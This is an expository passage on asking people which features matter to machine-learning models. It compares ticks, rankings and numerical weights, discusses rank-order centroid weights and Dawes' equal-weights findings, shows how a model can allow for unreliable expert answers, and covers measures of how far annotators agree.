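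Some recent tests use a second model in place of a person. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra training improved a model's questions to simulated users, raising one measure of word overlap from 0.4 to 0.68. Simulated users are cheap, but they may not represent people well. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented characters, the ranking of the methods roughly matched the human results for articles and email addresses but not for the ethics of stealing bread. Simulated users also can't show whether examples jog people's memories, because they work from profiles that are already written.

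A better design is to question real people about some things and deliberately leave others out. *Is That Clear?* (2026) does this with six everyday scenarios, including one about a smart lock, that each involve three smaller decisions. GPT-5 drafted questions for all 18 decisions, and participants answered questions about two of the three in each scenario. This lets the researchers compare how people respond when the assistant ignores a preference it asked about with how they respond when it gets an unasked one wrong. A study of relevance could similarly ask people about the words in some reviews but not others, then test whether the answers help only with what people were asked about.

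### When a faithful answer doesn't help

An answer can describe exactly what a person thinks and still fail this kind of test, for example because the model can't use it. Teso and Kersting built a set of small coloured images that fitted two different rules equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row. Because labels couldn't show which rule was meant, the researchers used simulated corrections to indicate one of them. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved clearly towards the intended rule. Another, which tends to spread its weight over many features, hardly changed, even though the corrections were perfect in both cases. A designer who had tried only the second classifier might have concluded that asking about features doesn't help.

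Replacing the model that reads the answers can change the result, even when the interviews stay the same. Li and colleagues gave the original interview transcripts to GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. Open questions still did best for articles but no longer did for email addresses. One participant had said that an address doesn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test. GPT-4 had predicted this, while GPT-4o interpreted the earlier answer more literally and predicted a rejection.

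An expert's answer may also repeat what the model has already learned. A system with a million papers, instead of 81, would have learned from the data that "neural" matters, so the expert's answer would still be accurate but would no longer improve the predictions. Most of the gains described here come from small datasets or short interviews, and they would probably shrink as the data grew.

Sincere answers about which features matter can make predictions worse when the system is predicting a fact that doesn't depend on people's opinions, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Most people dismiss the word "Chicago" as a clue, so a system that ignored it for that reason might catch fewer fake reviews. The same system could still be the right one for tailoring explanations, where the aim is to represent readers' views.

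A designer can also improve the score by changing people's answers, without understanding them any better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compare two paths and only the wording of the question varies. One version asks which path "reflects better decision-making", and the other asks which "has better immediate outcomes". Each wording is meant to bring people's answers closer to one of the mathematical models that learning algorithms assume. If it succeeds, the algorithm will fit the answers better, but a person who cares about both decision-making and immediate outcomes will have reported only the one that matches the algorithm's model.

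It helps to check an answer with the person as well as with the model. Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini (2021) reviewed 28 papers in *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* and saw opportunities for more rigour in how researchers draw on experts. One simple check is to show people a few new cases, mark the features the system now expects them to find relevant, and ask whether those features are the right ones. If they say yes but predictions haven't improved, the designer should look at the model or the data before rewriting the question.

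## How precise and how consistent the answers are

Ticks, rankings and numerical weights ask different things of a loan officer and give a model different information:

| Form of answer | What the loan officer has to do | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Decide whether each feature matters at all | Which features to use |
| Ranking | Compare the features with one another | Which features count for more, but not by how much |
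| Numerical weights | Compare the features and judge the size of each difference | An order and a size for every feature |

Finer answers take more work, especially when there are many features. Ranking five features takes at most ten comparisons between pairs, but ranking the 100 words of a short review would take hundreds. Lai and colleagues recommend asking people to tick or rank features because human reasons are often qualitative. This is good advice if people can't reliably give exact answers, or if exact answers barely improve models.

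### Whether people can give numbers

Lai and colleagues cite *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology. It reports that people rarely give or expect all the causes of an event. One short story about a fatal car accident contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people explain the accident with only a few of them. People also find statistics alone unsatisfying. For example, a student who asks why they scored 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class scored about the same.

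These findings support letting people pick out a few features, but people may also be able to say how much each feature counts. They may leave numbers out of an explanation simply because the listener doesn't need them. Some of the experiments that Miller reviews asked for graded judgements, with mixed results. In one, teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles in a picture, and players then rated each member's responsibility for the result. A mathematical model of responsibility predicted these ratings well. In another, people judging why Fred went to a restaurant rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

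Builders of expert systems had similar trouble with rules such as "if the engine will not turn over and the lights do not come on, the battery is flat with probability X". Choosing between 0.79, 0.9 and 0.95 for X is hard, and the choice can change the system's conclusions. Shadbolt reports that even expert physicians cannot accurately assess probabilities in their own field, and that people tend to neglect all but the ends and the middle of the scale. Many interviewers therefore avoid asking for probabilities. If people treat a relevance scale from 0 to 100 the same way, it will work much like a three-point scale.

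This is only indirect evidence about relevance, because the probability that a battery is flat is a fact about batteries, while a relevance weight expresses what the person thinks should count. People can sometimes report weights well. The renters in Morris and colleagues' study described their weights for nine features quite accurately, though only after making 100 choices with the features laid out in a table. A loan officer has a harder task when weighing income without knowing how much it varies between applicants.

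### What a ranking recovers

Suppose the loan officer ranks payment record first, income second and savings third. A model that adds up weighted features still needs numbers. The rank-order centroid method takes the average of all the sets of weights that add up to 1 and fit the ranking. With $K$ features, the weight of the feature in place $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=k}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

For three features this gives:

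- payment record: $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13)/3 = 0.611$
- income: $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13)/3 = 0.278$
- savings: $\tfrac13/3 = 0.111$

The formula for the centroid weights averages the three extreme cases that the ranking allows. Payment record could be all that matters (1, 0, 0), it could tie with income while savings count for nothing (½, ½, 0), or all three features could tie (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) evaluated three formulas for turning rankings into weights. All three were surprisingly good at identifying the best option, and the rank-order centroid was the most accurate.

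The centroid did less well against weights that people had given in real decisions. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas on a large sample of such weights. The closest on average was the sum reciprocal method, which combines two older formulas. The equal ratio method, in which each weight is 0.716 times the one before, did as well on three of the four measures. These are the weights that some of the methods give to three features:

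| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Equal ratio | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The centroid gives the top feature more weight than the other methods do. Its weights are correct on average if every set of weights that fits the ranking is equally likely, but the weights people state seem to be more even than the centroid's. Their real priorities may not be more even, because someone who is reluctant to give any feature a very low number will state even weights whatever they think.

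Numerical judgements may be worth collecting if people can give them. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) reports simulations in which people's answers contained random errors. Judgements of how many times more important one feature is than another led to better decisions than rankings when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when the errors were large. Both methods were much better than treating all features as equally important. The paper concludes that asking for ratios is usually worth the extra effort. However, the simulated errors were unbiased, and the advantage could disappear if a suggestion on the screen pulls everyone's numbers in the same direction.

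### When the size of a weight hardly matters

A much-cited argument against exact weights comes from Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. It summarises five studies in which people predicted an outcome from a set of features, and compares their predictions with those of several weighted sums. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome | Average judge | Weights inferred from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
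|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

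The random weights were random only in size, and each had the right direction, so higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. On average, random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges, and equal weights did better than both. Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. According to Dawes, regression may need 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights outperform equal ones. By that rule, Micallef and colleagues would have needed about 7,000 to 9,000 papers for their 457 keywords, but they had only 81 for training.

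Dawes argued that people are good at choosing features and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated how severe the disease was overall. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors recorded did.

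This is encouraging for yes-or-no answers, but a tick shows only that a feature matters, not in which direction, and equal weights are useless without the direction. If the direction isn't clear from the data, asking "Does this count for or against the applicant?" takes little effort and may help a model more than asking for a number would.

Sizes often matter little because different weighted sums of the same features tend to put cases in a similar order. Take two features, $X$ and $Y$, measured on the same scale. One model gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$, and another does the reverse. If the correlation between the features is $r$, the correlation between the two models' scores is

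$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

When the features are unrelated, this comes to 0.80, an example that Dawes gives. When $r$ is 0.5, it rises to 0.93. But when $r$ is −0.5, so that cases strong on one feature tend to be weak on the other, it falls to 0.50, and when $r$ is −0.8, it falls to zero. Weights therefore matter most when the features conflict, as they do for these two invented applicants:

| | Payment record | Income | Savings | Score with equal weights | Score with centroid weights |
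|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Applicant B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Equal weights favour B, while the centroid weights favour A. The officer's ranking isn't enough to determine which is right, because A scores higher only if payment record carries more than half the total weight. An officer whose true weights are 40%, 35% and 25% would give the same ranking but prefer B. The designer can settle this without a full set of numbers by asking, "Does payment record matter more than income and savings together?"

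Such conflicts are common on shortlists, because someone has usually already removed the applicants who are worse on everything. This may help explain why equal weights did well in the studies Dawes reviewed but badly in the 1998 simulations. Dawes measured how well each model predicted an outcome across a whole group, while the simulations measured how good the decisions were.

Rough weights can work even when features interact. In the ellipse study, an ellipse's value was $ij + jk + ik$, where the letters stand for its size, elongation and greyness. The effect of each feature depended on the other two, yet a sum with equal weights had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because more of any feature always meant a higher value. Rough weights fail when one feature reverses the effect of another, as "expecting" does to "bad" in the film review. More exact weights for single words would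 fail there too, so the designer has to ask about phrases or combinations.

### Allowing for mistakes in the answers

A learning system can use either rough or exact answers without taking them at face value. In a paper that came before their study of sliders, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, treat each answer as a measurement that may be wrong. Their model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Each feature $j$ is either irrelevant, with a coefficient $w_j$ of exactly zero, or relevant, with a coefficient that may be positive or negative. An expert can report on a feature in one of two ways:

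$$\text{stated coefficient} \sim N(w_j, \omega^2), \qquad P(\text{correct answer about relevance}) = \pi$$

Experts who give a value for a feature's coefficient are right on average, with a typical error of $\omega$, while those who say only whether the feature is relevant are correct with probability $\pi$.

For their experiment with real people, Daee and colleagues set $\pi$ to 0.7 and assumed at the start that 30% of words were relevant. When a person says that a word is relevant, the probability rises to

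$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = 50\%$$

When a person says that a feature isn't relevant, the probability that it is relevant falls from 30% to about 16%. A rejection is therefore informative, which it was not in Micallef and colleagues' model. If the system gave more weight to the person's answers, with $\pi$ at 0.95, the answer "relevant" would raise the probability to 89%.

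Numbers work in a similar way. Suppose the system already knows that a feature is relevant but has no data on its coefficient, and relevant coefficients are typically about 1 in size. An expert puts this one at 0.8. The system multiplies the answer by $1/(1+\omega^2)$:

| Typical error of the expert's numbers | Estimate after an answer of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 |

An unreliable number does little harm as long as the designer has a realistic idea of how unreliable it is. But a designer who sets the error at 0.1 when it is really 2 will build a system that accepts bad guesses almost unchanged.

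Daee and colleagues compared stated coefficients with answers about relevance in simulations with ten training cases and between 12 and 200 features, ten of which were relevant. As expected, stated coefficients improved the predictions more, since a coefficient includes a direction and a size and "relevant" includes neither. But the simulated experts' coefficients had a typical error of only 0.1, and few people could estimate the effect of the word "great" on a star rating that closely. The simulations show how much accurate coefficients would help, but not whether people can supply them.

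In the experiment with real people, ten students and researchers marked each of 824 words and phrases from kitchen appliance reviews as "relevant", "not relevant" or "uncertain", without giving numbers. In simulated sessions afterwards, a program with 100 training reviews picked one word at a time and looked up the person's answer. The answers made the predictions more accurate. For all ten people, the improvement came faster when the program started with the words it calculated would be most informative than when it picked words in random order.

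### How far people agree about what to mark

A value of 0.7 for $\pi$ implies that people are wrong about three words in ten. To find out how reliable people's marks really are, researchers often compare the marks that different people make on the same text. The simplest measure, the share of words on which two readers agree, is misleading because most words are irrelevant. Suppose two readers each mark ten words in a review of 100 words and have five in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, which makes 90%. But readers who marked ten words at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

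$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each reader left out half of the words the other chose, and the kappa of 0.44 reflects this better than the 90% agreement, which makes them sound nearly unanimous.

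One cause of low agreement is that people are inconsistent with themselves. In Riley and colleagues' study, translators changed or deleted roughly a third of a colleague's error marks, but also nearly a fifth of their own. So about half of the apparent disagreement between colleagues would be expected even if the same person did the job twice.

A second cause is that a text often contains more evidence than a reader needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined six collections of texts in which people had marked the reasons for a label. They used two scores, both of which depend on a classifier's confidence in its prediction:

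- Sufficiency is 1 minus the drop in confidence when the classifier sees only the marked words.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when it sees everything except the marked words.

A classifier might be 95% confident that a review is positive, 90% confident when it sees only the words "beautiful" and "smiling", and 85% confident when those words are removed. The sufficiency of the two words is 0.95, so they are almost enough on their own. Their comprehensiveness is only 0.10, so the rest of the review supports the same conclusion nearly as well, and another reader could have marked entirely different words and given an equally good reason.

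Real marks often have this property. With Carton and colleagues' most accurate classifier, comprehensiveness averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 in the six collections. They also removed marked words at random, a few at a time, and measured how the two scores fell. The marks were redundant in all three collections where the task was to classify a single text: film reviews, short snippets of film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks. Where the task was to check a claim or answer a question against a passage, the marked words tended to depend more on one another.

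Instructions also affect how much of the evidence people mark. The people who marked the film reviews were not told to find all the evidence, and they marked 11% of the words. The people who read the Wikipedia comments had to mark every personal attack, but one still missed the second attack in a short comment. If a comment contained no attack, they had nothing to mark, because the evidence was the absence of any insult. A system that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will get such cases wrong.

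Incomplete marks can still be useful. A classifier trained and tested on only the marked parts of film reviews was more accurate than one trained and tested on the full text, although this was not true of the snippets or the Wikipedia comments. However, people had marked the test reviews too, so a system used in practice would first have to learn to predict the marks.

People may also be answering slightly different questions. Miller's survey shows that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and often leave the alternative unsaid. When asked why an animal is a beetle, someone comparing it with a spider will mention its six legs, but someone comparing it with a fly won't, because flies also have six legs. Similarly, a reader explaining why a review is positive and not negative may pick "beautiful", while one explaining why it is positive but not ecstatic may pick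 "slow". A form that states the comparison would remove some of this disagreement.

### Mistakes and real differences of view

Some disagreement remains even when everyone understands the question and answers carefully. The differences between demographic groups in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* may be an example. A model that assumes one correct answer for each word, like that of Daee and colleagues, has to treat such differences as errors. This makes sense if the system predicts an outside fact, such as a product's star rating. But if the system is meant to show each reader the words they consider relevant, it needs to learn those differences.

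Asking the same people twice helps to distinguish mistakes from differences of view. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers say that "slow" is relevant in a review, and 60 say so again a month later. If only about 36 say so both times, which is the number expected by chance, the readers have no settled opinion. If 57 do, most of them have a firm view and they disagree. A researcher who asks only once sees a split of 60 to 40 in either case. The second round should come late enough that people don't remember their first answers.

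People who disagree about weights may still agree about which features matter. Dawes describes a dispute in the 1970s over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers cared about how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders, but they couldn't agree on how to weigh these concerns. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested weighting them equally and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each one. The method identified a bullet that was more effective than the one in use and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. For all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so the choice of weights mattered less than it might seem. If someone had asked the policymakers for exact weights at the start, they might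 have kept arguing about the numbers.

### Finer answers, more cases or more people

Numerical weights are most likely to be worth the effort when there are only a few features, the features conflict, and the person knows how much each one varies. A designer can do a simple test of whether the weights are reliable by asking a loan officer to weight the features in the same five applications twice, a week apart. If income gets 40 one week and 30 the next, while payment record goes from 35 to 45, the weights don't even support a ranking of the two. If the order stays the same but the gaps change a lot, a ranking keeps most of the reliable information.

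The system also has to be able to use the extra detail. Lai and colleagues' belief prediction model learns from words labelled relevant or irrelevant, so it could not use the difference if a reader gave "beautiful" an 8 and "smiling" a 6. But a designer can always simplify detailed answers later. In Carton and colleagues' study, people had rated every phrase in short film-review snippets. The researchers converted these ratings into marks, from which the ratings can't be recovered, by keeping each phrase whose rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase within it.

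For predicting outside facts, another option is to collect more data instead of more answers. Daee and colleagues compared the two for star ratings, starting from 100 reviews. They counted how many extra reviews, or how many answers about the relevance of words, the model needed to reach a given error:

| Target error | Extra reviews, picked at random | Extra reviews, picked by the program | Answers about random words | Answers about words picked by the program |
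|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, 1.18 | 94 | 12 | 185 | 25 |
| Restaurants, 1.16 | 241 | 44 | 324 | 85 |
| Kitchen appliances, 1.95 | 44 | 43 | over 200 | 43 |

An answer about a well-chosen word was worth roughly half a well-chosen review for restaurants and about one for kitchen appliances. There is little reason to ask people for such answers when rated reviews are free, but a few dozen answers are well worth collecting when each new case is another patient in a clinical trial. The answers in this comparison came from a simulated expert that had in effect learned from thousands of other reviews, so real people would probably need to give more of them. The table also shows that the choice of questions matters a lot. To reach an error of 1.18 for restaurants, the model needed 25 answers about well-chosen words but 185 about random ones.

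Asking about more cases is also more useful than asking for exact weights when a feature's relevance depends on context. An exact weight for "slow" in one review won't show whether the word matters in a review of a different kind of film, but a judgment on a review of that kind will. And a reader who has judged only ten reviews hasn't judged most of the words in the next hundred.

Asking more people helps when the problem is careless or uncertain answers. If each person is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The gain is smaller if everyone has seen the same highlights, because they may then make the same mistakes. If people have a stable disagreement, split 60 to 40, asking more of them only measures the split more precisely, and a majority vote still misrepresents two readers in five. A system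 that explains films can keep separate settings for the two groups, but a bank needs one rule for all its applicants, so if its loan officers firmly disagree about whether income should count, someone has to decide who is right.
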